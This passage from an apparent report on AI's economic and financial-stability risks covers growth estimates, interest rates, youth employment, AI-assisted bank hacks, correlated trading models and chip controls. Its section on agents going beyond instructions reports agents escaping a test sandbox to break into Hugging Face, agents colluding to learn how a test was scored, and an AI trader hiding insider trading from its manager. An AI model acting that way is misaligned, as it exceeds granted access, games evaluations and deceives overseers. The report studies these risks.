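AI might also get around the bottlenecks by speeding up research. Korinek and Suh show that automated innovation can raise the return on everything, including labour, and that enough of it can keep growth accelerating. Barhoumi and colleagues are more cautious because each new idea may be harder to find than the last and researchers still have to check the results. If laboratory experiments take months, even an AI that thinks faster has to wait for them to finish.

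### How far apart the growth estimates are

Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could affect a fifth of tasks, that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that the average cost saving would be about 14%. Multiplying these together gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. The IMF's range from the previous chapter has a midpoint of almost half a percentage point a year, roughly seven times Acemoglu's annual rate.

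In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) define transformative AI that remains under human control as AI that brings growth of more than 30% a year. They cite a 2023 survey in which 64% of European economists expected AI to raise world growth to 4–6% over the next decade, although many added that they expected a smaller increase.

| Estimate | Growth | Basis |
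|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points a year extra | Companies automate less than 5% of tasks |
| IMF, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | 0.1–0.8 points a year extra | Varies with adoption and countries' readiness |
| European economists, in Chow and colleagues | 4–6% a year worldwide | Survey answers |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% a year | Machines can do every task |
| Chow and colleagues | Over 30% a year | A definition, not a forecast |

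Different views of AI's abilities explain only part of the gap. If AI took over half of all tasks and cut their cost by 30%, Acemoglu's method would give a productivity gain of 15%, or about 1.4% a year for ten years. That would be a historic boom, but far below 18% a year, because his method counts each saving once. Explosive growth requires a loop in which machines help build more machines or invent better ones. Acemoglu's inputs predate AI agents that can do hours of research work on their own, so his own estimate is probably too low for the late 2020s. The World Bank (2026) calls AI's effect on productivity "highly uncertain".

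### Why fast growth would raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders can therefore charge more. Economists express this as

*r* = δ + γ*g*

where *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and *g* is the yearly growth in what each person consumes. δ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later. γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who becomes 10% richer values an extra dollar about 10% less.

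With δ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. The 30% growth in Chow and colleagues' definition would give 31%. Korinek and Suh set δ at 4% and γ at 2, so their 18% growth implies a rate of 40%.

Fear of extinction would also raise rates, since people save less for a future they may not live to see. In the formula, the perceived risk adds to δ. If people came to believe that AI had a 2% chance each year of killing everyone, the rate would rise by about two percentage points even with no extra growth. An observer therefore couldn't tell from high rates alone whether investors expected fast growth or feared extinction.

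Smaller changes also matter to central banks, which try to judge the natural rate, the real interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers over how AI will affect it. With γ at 1, the IMF's half a point of extra growth would raise the natural rate by half a point. A central bank that missed the change would keep interest rates too low and let inflation rise.

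### Who would lose on a long bond

A bond that pays 100 in 30 years and nothing before then is worth 100/1.04³⁰, or about 31, at an interest rate of 4%, and about 6 at 10%. If the rate rose from 4% to 10% just after an investor bought the bond, the investor would lose about four-fifths of the purchase price on paper, even though the borrower was certain to pay. The investor could still wait 30 years for the 100, but everyone else would be far richer by then, so the money would buy a much smaller share of the economy.

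Pension funds and life insurers hold many long bonds because they have promised to pay people decades from now. When rates rise, the present value of those promises falls along with the price of the bonds, so a fund whose bonds match its pensions may be no worse off overall, but it can still run out of cash. In September 2022, British pension funds that had bought government bonds with borrowed money faced sudden demands for collateral when yields jumped. They sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed yields higher, until the Bank of England stepped in and bought £19 billion of bonds.

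Banks are more exposed because depositors can withdraw their money at any time. Silicon Valley Bank had put customers' deposits into long-dated bonds, and it failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of those bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Rates had risen by about five percentage points over a year. If investors suddenly came to expect explosive growth, they could reprice long-dated bonds in days.

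Borrowers who had fixed their rates, such as homeowners with long mortgages and governments with long-dated debt, would gain what their lenders lost. But governments have to refinance old loans, and when the interest rate exceeds the growth rate, their debt grows relative to the economy unless they collect more in tax than they spend on everything besides interest. If γ is 1, the interest rate stays one percentage point above the growth rate however fast the economy grows. If γ is 2, growth of 10% implies an interest rate of 21%. For a government that owed a full year's national income and had refinanced all its old loans, debt would then rise from 100% to about 110% of national income in the first year.

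A country would be worst off if it paid the higher rate without getting the growth. If AI pushed world interest rates to 11% while the country's economy grew by 2%, the same debt would rise by about 9% of national income in a year. Barhoumi and colleagues single out heavily indebted governments because rates could rise on expectations alone, years before AI delivered any extra output.

The effect on shares is less clear. By the valuation formula in the previous chapter, a share is worth 1/(*r* − *g*) times next year's payout. If γ is 1 and δ is 1%, that multiple is 100 at any growth rate, because faster growth raises *r* and *g* equally. If γ is 2, the multiple falls from 33 when growth is 2% to 9 when growth is 10%. These calculations leave out risk and assume that payouts grow in line with the economy. Profits could grow faster than the economy if wages were falling, and fear of extinction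 would lower share prices in any case. For these reasons, Chow and colleagues think that shares are a poor guide to what investors believe about AI. Land is also hard to value. In Korinek and Suh's model, rents on scarce resources rise in step with output, but a higher interest rate reduces what a buyer would pay today for those future rents.

### Whether bond markets expect transformative AI

If very fast growth or extinction would raise interest rates, then low rates suggest that investors expect neither. Chow and colleagues first made this argument in an online post, when real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They wrote that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating how likely it was. In the second case, anyone could profit by betting on higher rates.

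Chow and colleagues tested whether growth and real interest rates move together. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts for 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. No country in the data expected growth of 30%, so the argument depends on the pattern holding far outside anything economists have observed.

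Several objections concern the formula itself, and the paper discusses some of them:

- Uncertainty encourages saving. If γ is 2 and people expect 10% growth but think it could easily be 20 points higher or lower (one standard deviation), the real rate is about 13% instead of 21%.
- New products could keep extra money valuable. Someone who could buy another 20 healthy years would still want to save, however rich they expected to be.
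- People may care mainly about how they compare with others. If everyone got rich together, nobody would have much reason to save less.

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution, makes a similar complaint, that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

More awkward evidence comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, in which Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks. To check that this was not chance, they compared the releases with other dates in the same years. They also used forecasts on the website Metaculus to separate releases that made AGI seem closer from those that made it seem further away. The falls were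 statistically significant only for the first group.

The standard formula would then imply that good news about AI made investors gloomier about growth, or less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that an average release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. They also offer explanations that don't require investors to be gloomier about growth. The gains from AI may go to rich households that save much of their income and want safe bonds, or the people who buy safe bonds may expect to lose out. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster productivity growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

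The size of the estimated effect is a reason for caution. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, worked from an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper and put the combined effect of the 2023–24 releases at a 1.5 percentage point fall in long-term yields, which averaged about 4.25%. It is hard to believe that a handful of chatbot releases lowered yields that much. Andrews and Farboodi report that Björkegren also found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. So investors may be reacting to who will collect the profits as well as to how fast the economy will grow.

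In 2026 borrowing costs rose, and a columnist for Reuters attributed part of the rise to AI. Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years, and that much demand for capital can push up rates whether or not anybody expects AGI. Klein, who writes the newsletter The Overshoot, notes that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, from a starting point well above today's. Barhoumi and colleagues saw little sign in April that markets were pricing in extremely fast growth. That seems a fair reading, but given all the ways the link can fail, low rates are only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

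### The IMF's scenario exercise

On the second day of the IMF's workshop, about 45 people from the IMF and outside bodies such as Google DeepMind and the Federal Reserve worked through two scenarios for the next five years. Both assumed that AI would match human experts by the early 2030s and be capable of most mental and physical work, a timetable taken from the heads of AI companies. The scenarios differed only in how quickly businesses and governments adopted AI. Small groups first discussed what would happen if policy stayed the same, and then how governments might respond.

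In the "baseline diffusion" scenario, regulation, public resistance and a lack of infrastructure slow the adoption of AI. Investors lose patience in 2027 because returns fall short, and companies that borrowed to build data centres get into trouble. The scenario combines highly capable AI with the financial disappointment that the previous chapter described. Older workers keep their jobs for longer because they have licences, unions and political support, while younger workers face more risk and some stop looking for work.

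In the "runaway diffusion" scenario, AI agents help spread the technology, robots build more robots, and some companies have no employees. Output grows faster, but households that lose their incomes default on their loans, which hurts banks. Factories move back to rich countries because robots cost less than workers abroad. It is unclear whether inflation would rise or fall. Automation increases supply and unemployed people spend less, which would lower prices, but companies also compete for capital, which would raise them.

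A central bank would find it harder to judge how much spare capacity this economy had, because unemployment, the usual measure, is less informative when machines do most of the work. Unemployment insurance would also work less well if people had no new jobs to move into, so participants wanted support that did not depend on past employment.

The exercise gives no growth or unemployment figures and does not estimate how likely either scenario is. It is more useful as a test of whether present institutions would cope. Even slow adoption led to a market correction and serious trouble for young workers in the exercise, so governments cannot rely on regulation and inertia to prevent these problems.

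### What employment figures show so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on young workers. It uses monthly records of individual workers from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States, to compare people of the same age in jobs more and less exposed to AI. The August 2026 revision includes data up to June.

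Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the 40% of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the rest, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. The headline is misleading because 19% is roughly how far the exposed group fell behind the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), not how much its employment fell. The Greek news site Newsit puts the gap at 15% in July 2025, whereas The Indian Express gives 13% for last year, so it is uncertain how fast the gap has grown.

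Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and pay changed little. Across workers of all ages, employment in the most and least exposed jobs was about the same. The losses were concentrated in jobs that use knowledge from textbooks and manuals. Experienced workers did better where they had learned by practice. For example, a company might give a junior accountant's routine entries to AI but still want the senior accountant who knows which entries look wrong.

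There are good reasons to think AI played a part. The gap remains when technology companies are left out. Neither higher interest rates nor remote work fully explains it, and it kept growing well after interest rates peaked. But InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) lists important reservations. The study describes a pattern and does not prove a cause. Accounting for education narrows the gap, some of the trends began before generative AI was common, and national surveys show smaller differences than the ADP data.

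Surveys of adoption are hard to interpret too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one in which 46% of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025. At about that time, the US Census Bureau found that only around 9% of firms used AI to produce goods or services. Both figures can be right, because employees can use a chatbot without their firm changing how it operates. The Census figure is closer to the right input for growth models, since the large gains come when a firm reorganises around the technology.

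None of this evidence can show whether AGI is near. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise before they collapse, so we would expect steady pay in 2026 under both that scenario and ordinary growth. The gap for young workers is no more decisive, because a tool that did only junior office work and never improved could produce the same gap. A better early sign would be falling pay among experienced workers in many occupations at once while output grew quickly.

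### Why automation may come in recessions

Displacement may also come in bursts, during recessions. In good times, a company loses sales if it stops to reorganise, and dismissing staff damages morale. In a recession, staff are less busy and the company is already cutting jobs, so it can reorganise with less disruption and rehire fewer people when demand returns.

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all the decline in routine jobs in the United States since the 1980s had happened during downturns. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn examined online job advertisements after the 2008 crisis and found that employers raised their skill requirements more in the cities where the recession was worst. Companies in those cities also invested more in technology, and the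 higher requirements were still in place years later.

The pattern may not hold everywhere. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that industries that did more routine work, or were more exposed to robots, did not recover their jobs more slowly after recent recessions (*Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, 2017). Companies also find it harder to borrow for new machinery in a slump, though this would matter less for AI, which they can rent by the month.

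An AI-led market crash could speed up the loss of jobs to AI. Existing models would still work, and data centres short of customers would cut their prices. Employers with falling sales would have a reason to reduce their wage bills, and could use AI to do it cheaply. If a central bank cut interest rates to bring back the old jobs, many of them might not return even when demand recovered.

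## AI-assisted attacks and automated trading in the financial system

AI can also harm the financial system directly, whether or not AI companies make money. Criminals can use it to attack banks. An AI agent can cause damage nobody asked for while carrying out an assigned task. Trading systems that work as intended can cause a crash if too many of them sell at once. Each risk needs its own remedy. Better passwords can help keep criminals out of banks, for example, but a wave of selling may call for a trading halt.

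Mint reports that 43% of respondents to the Fed's autumn survey, or about ten people, named cyberattacks as a risk to financial stability, up from 20% in the spring. Respondents also rated cyberattacks and unsustainable public debt as potentially the most damaging risks, according to Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026).

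### The attacks on South Korean banks

In early October 2026, seven South Korean financial firms reported that intruders had stolen personal data. Yegaram Savings Bank lost data on about 40,000 people and Shinhan Bank on about 25,000, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*. The same internet address appeared in all seven cases, so the authorities suspect a single attacker. The intruder avoided the banks' well-protected core systems and got in through weaker ones, such as a service for loan brokers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* reports that Shinhan took more than 15 hours to notice the intrusion and KB Kookmin Bank took almost 68.

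President Lee Jae Myung at first said only that "signs have emerged" of AI use in the hacks on South Korean banks, as The Business Times' *South Korea investigates possible use of AI in hacks on its banks* (2026) reports. Investigators had found traces of ARTEX, an open-source program that connects existing AI models to hacking tools and was meant for security testing. On 13 November the FBI said that hackers using ARTEX had stolen the data of about 67,000 people from South Korean institutions, according to the Greek news site Enikos. It is still unclear how much of the work the software did without human help.

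The chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission saw no sign that the thieves had obtained data they could use directly for payments, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The Korea Times' *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks still fell by 20 trillion won ($15 billion), or 3%, in the 11 days to 11 October. The timing suggests that the attacks may have contributed, but companies also move a lot of money near the end of a quarter. The total includes Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank, which had blocked the intruder. If fear drove the withdrawals, Shinhan should have lost a larger share of its deposits than those two, but the combined figure doesn't show each bank's losses. Silicon Valley Bank, by comparison,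 lost about a quarter of its deposits in one day.

### How trouble at one bank could spread

An attack that locked customers out of their accounts would be much more dangerous than a data theft. People who can't reach their money can't pay rent or wages, and customers of other banks may withdraw their money in case their bank is next. Banks lend out most of what they take in, so even a healthy one can run out of cash if too many people withdraw at once. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, warned in July 2026 that large cyber disruptions could set off runs on companies or countries that seem less secure. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026), the ESRB's scenarios include coordinated attacks on payment systems, made worse by misinformation.

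Banks also rely on payments from one another. In November 1985 a software fault at the Bank of New York stopped it from delivering government bonds to buyers and collecting the money, while it still had to pay for the bonds it received. It borrowed more than $20 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve, and the disruption did not spread. The loan solved the problem because the bank's records were intact. It could not have done so if an attacker had altered the records, because nobody would have known who owed what.

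### Shared suppliers

A failure at a shared supplier can also disrupt many banks at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at banks. Criminals can also use a supplier to reach its customers. Enikos reports that hackers broke into a cloud backup provider and used its connections to try to enter more than 2,250 customers' systems.

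The ECB examined this dependence in a special feature of its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026). It covers major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026. Malicious acts caused relatively few of them, and most of those did little harm, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). About a fifth of incidents began at outside suppliers, though Income Magazine's *BCE*, a Romanian version of the same Reuters report, gives the share as a third.

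These figures are evidence against the idea that hackers cause most banking failures. But counting incidents gives a small outage the same weight as a disaster, and a supplier that fails once in ten years could do more damage than hundreds of minor faults at individual banks. Most of the period the figures cover also came before the attacks in South Korea.

AI models add another layer of suppliers. The review's companion feature, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), covers the use of AI by financial firms and the wider economy. Almost nine in ten significant euro-area banks already use generative AI, according to *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, a Brussels Times report on a speech by ECB president Christine Lagarde. She also said that a provider suspended two advanced models in June after a US export-control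 order, abruptly cutting off European users. Banks that had built their fraud checks on those models would all have needed replacements immediately.

In May 2024, Leitner, Singh and colleagues at the ECB warned in *The rise of artificial intelligence* that if financial firms used AI widely and bought it from a few suppliers, some of those suppliers could become too big to fail.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

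In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. About 700 of them got out of the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August investigation found that some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They appeared to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The Business Times reports that in June, OpenAI agents also got into an Australian government data portal with information on the public health insurance system.

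The agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them, but nobody had approved their methods and no thief had chosen the targets. The incidents show that agents can get past real companies' defences. They are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would try, because OpenAI had told the Hugging Face agents to look for weaknesses. None of the 2026 incidents, including the thefts in South Korea, caused a financial crisis.

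An AI agent could do harm without hacking anything. Lagarde cited an experiment in which an AI model, playing a trader, acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. An agent told to keep a company's cash safe might read a false rumour about the company's bank and move $200 million elsewhere within seconds, without asking anyone. If 500 such companies rented the same agent, $100 billion could leave the bank before a person had checked the rumour.

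The failure of older trading software gives some idea of how far a single fault can spread. In 2012, a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in 45 minutes. Knight needed a rescue, but the market kept working because no other firm had the fault.

### Why similar models are more dangerous than bad ones

Suppose ten funds each use an AI model to decide when to sell, and each model gives a false alarm on 5% of trading days. A fund that gets a false alarm sells $1 billion of shares. Other investors can absorb up to $3 billion of these sales in a day, but anything more causes a sharp fall in prices.

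If all ten funds use the same model, they all get the false alarm on the same day and sell $10 billion. If they use different models whose errors are unrelated, usually no more than one or two funds sell. The table assumes 250 trading days a year.

| Models | False alarms per fund | How often sales exceed $3bn | Usual sales on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different | 5% of days | Once in about four years | $4bn |
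| One shared | 5% of days | 12 or 13 days a year | $10bn |
| One shared, more accurate | 1% of days | 2 or 3 days a year | $10bn |

The first two rows have the same average sales, $0.5 billion a day, and the same chance of each fund being wrong, and differ only in timing. In the last row, the shared model makes a fifth as many mistakes, yet sharp falls are still about ten times as frequent as with ten different, mediocre models. Each fund would be right to switch to the more accurate model, but the market would be more fragile once they all had.

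Real funds fall somewhere between these cases. Models from different companies may be trained on much of the same data and so make some of the same mistakes. The funds also all react to prices, so the first few sales can prompt the rest. Funds that have borrowed may then have to sell regardless of what their models recommend.

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors in a mutual fund. When investors withdraw, a fund may have to sell assets cheaply, and those who stay bear the loss, so investors have a reason to leave before others do. The simulated investors that were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. If an algorithm loses money early on by staying invested, it learns to withdraw and then never gets the experience that would correct the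 mistake.

In a game studied by Anand and colleagues, investors run by large language models never withdrew when the investments were sound. In middling conditions, their choices varied and were hard to predict. Anand and colleagues conclude that the type of AI can itself affect stability. The game is much simpler than a real market, but it shows that more automation does not necessarily lead to more panic.

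Markets' exposure today depends on what counts as automation. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. In a survey Lagarde cited, only 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Both figures can be true if most algorithms decide how to carry out an order and people still decide whether to place it.

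### Whether AI helps defenders as much

Banks can use AI to find their own weaknesses before criminals do. Woori, one of the two big South Korean banks that kept the intruder out, uses an AI tool to run practice attacks on its systems, though nobody has shown that these tests stopped the intruder.

AI attackers also have weaknesses. The security firm Horizon3 found that 21 AI models fell for decoys such as fake login details 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. Another firm, Ensign InfoSecurity, tested ten leading models. All broke into its test system, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. Both firms sell security services, and the weaknesses they found may not last. Lagarde said the latest models had completed every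 step of a simulated 32-step attack that models from late 2025 could only partly complete.

Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, thinks attackers may have the advantage in the short term because financial firms face higher costs and more restrictions when they adopt the newest AI, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti. Finding flaws faster helps a bank only if it can also fix them faster. In October security firms used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. After they published the flaws, Cloudflare saw hacking attempts rise into the millions. A large bank might install a fix the same day, while a loan broker connected to its systems might take weeks.

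In trading, faster analysis can correct mistaken prices. If a false rumour pushes a bank's shares down by 10%, a fund whose system checks the facts in seconds can buy them cheaply, and its purchases push the price back up. But this only works if some models produce higher valuations than the ones driving the sales.

### Proposed safeguards

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to consider how much they depend on a supplier before signing a contract. It also lets EU authorities oversee the most critical suppliers directly, but it does not limit how much of the financial system one supplier can serve. A regulator could set such a cap, for example by forbidding any one cloud company to serve banks that together handle more than 30% of a country's payments. This would limit the damage from a single failure, but it could push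 some banks towards less secure suppliers. The ECB feature notes that large providers often have privileged access to the AI models that are best at cyber defence. A cap would also achieve little if the smaller suppliers all rented the same model.

US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, and until the next day if it falls by 20%. Much shorter pauses can also work. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, a five-second stop in futures trading was enough for prices to begin recovering. A halt gives people time to spot a false alarm, but it helps much less if funds all use that time to rerun the same model on the same data.

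Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review* reports that South Korea's regulators ordered firms to share the addresses and records of attempted intrusions, then alerted about 500 firms. Such warnings work well against an attacker who reuses an address, but they must arrive quickly. The ESRB has warned that the time between the first use of a flaw and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours, and KB Kookmin took longer than that to notice its own breach. Banks may also delay reporting if they fear losing customers, so there is a good case for letting them tell supervisors in confidence first.

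The ECB gave euro-area banks until 31 October 2026 to submit plans against AI-enabled attacks. An ECB feature also suggests telling customers to hold "sufficient cash" in case their bank is affected. This advice is meant to prevent a bank run and is sensible in quiet times, but giving it during an attack could start one.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents trade inside controlled "sandbox" economies with audit trails, reputation systems and human oversight. For finance, a regulator could require every agent to have a legally responsible owner and a limit on how much money it can move without a person's approval. The regulator would also need to test agents in groups, because an agent that is harmless alone may do harm among a thousand copies of itself. Banning agents from communicating would not be enough to prevent collusion, since Lagarde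 cited simulations in which trading programs learned to collude without exchanging messages.

Supervisors could begin by asking each large fund which models it uses and which decisions it leaves to them, because a fund's accounts show what it owns and owes but not whether other funds would sell on the same signal.

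## Control over chips, models and computing power as leverage between states

A bank that loses access to its AI model because the supplier's systems crashed can usually expect it back within days. If a foreign government ordered the cut-off, the bank may have to wait until that government gets what it wants.

### What makes a supply a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a supply that few control and others cannot quickly replace. Many companies have market power, which lets them charge more than they could with stronger competitors. Whoever controls a chokepoint can also demand things besides money, because buyers have nowhere else to go for months or years.

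A large market share doesn't prove that a supply is a chokepoint. A rough measure of what a buyer would lose in a cut-off is

loss = *d* × (*T* − *S*)

where *d* is the cost of each day without the supply, *T* is the number of days it takes to replace it and *S* is how many days the buyer's stocks last. If stocks last longer than replacement takes, the loss is zero.

In an invented example, a factory loses $5 million for every day it stands idle and keeps 60 days of stock. One supplier has 95% of the market for a solvent, but other companies could start making it within 30 days, so a cut-off would cost the factory nothing. Another supplier has only 40% of the market for a lens, but its competitors have no spare capacity and need three years to expand. Losing that supplier could cost the factory about $5.2 billion.

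### The AI supply chain

The table follows the supply chain from the machines that make chips to the finished models. The data centre figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), which surveyed large AI computing sites but captured only a minority of the world's total. The replacement times are rough estimates for a rich country starting from little.

| Step | Who controls it | Time to replace |
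|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial seller of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns | A decade or more |
| Chip factories | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan | Five years or more |
| Chip design | Nvidia designs well over half of AI chips, measured by computing power | Two to four years |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds AI chips | Three to five years |
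| Data centres | The United States had about 75% of surveyed computing power and China 15% | One to three years |
| Power | Mostly local, but three companies make most large gas turbines | Two to seven years |
| Models | A few US companies have the most capable ones, and Chinese companies come next | Days for routine work, unknown for the best models |

Chipmaking machines are the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine and that Beijing wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Data centres look easier to replace, provided a country can still buy the chips to put in them.

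### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) explains how governments exploit such positions. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A government with legal power over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). One of the paper's examples is SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

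The United States can do both with AI. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, but the United States claims legal authority over advanced chips that foreign companies make with American technology. That authority continues after the chips are built into foreign servers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Washington also learns more as its controls spread. A rule of November 2026 requires exporters to keep records of who owns the customers of foreign data centres. Model developers see even more. Anthropic keeps data from customers of its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate misuse (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). There is no public evidence that US agencies have used such records to study foreign companies, but Farrell and Newman's theory suggests that they would be tempted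 to.

### US controls on chips

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200. That chip is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Officials now judge each export application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Exports to China and Macau can't exceed half of what US customers receive, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and chips that pass through the United States incur a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

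The US approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but China then held back imports. Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November because China, which wants to depend less on US technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation. At an assumed price of $27,000 each, that would be fewer than 90,000 H200s, so the quarter's sales can explain only a fraction of the chips in Hong Kong.

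Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

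A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800 and makes the limit roughly 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same limit. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California law. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power to run many services, but not enough to train a leading model.

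The rule also applies when a company from elsewhere rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese customer, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is a US company that reports monthly.

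How much China loses depends on enforcement. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would be rented abroad and another 7% would come from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

### Claims that Chinese companies copied American models

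Chip controls don't stop a company from learning from a rival's model. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can cost much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had done this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

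Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check most of their evidence. Developers also routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. But if the claims are right, some of the progress credited to Chinese self-sufficiency still depends on access to American models.

### China's counter-leverage

China's best-known leverage is over raw materials. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which goes into some semiconductors, along with about 80% of natural graphite and 36% of mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider US chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce and later extended the suspension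 to 27 January 2027.

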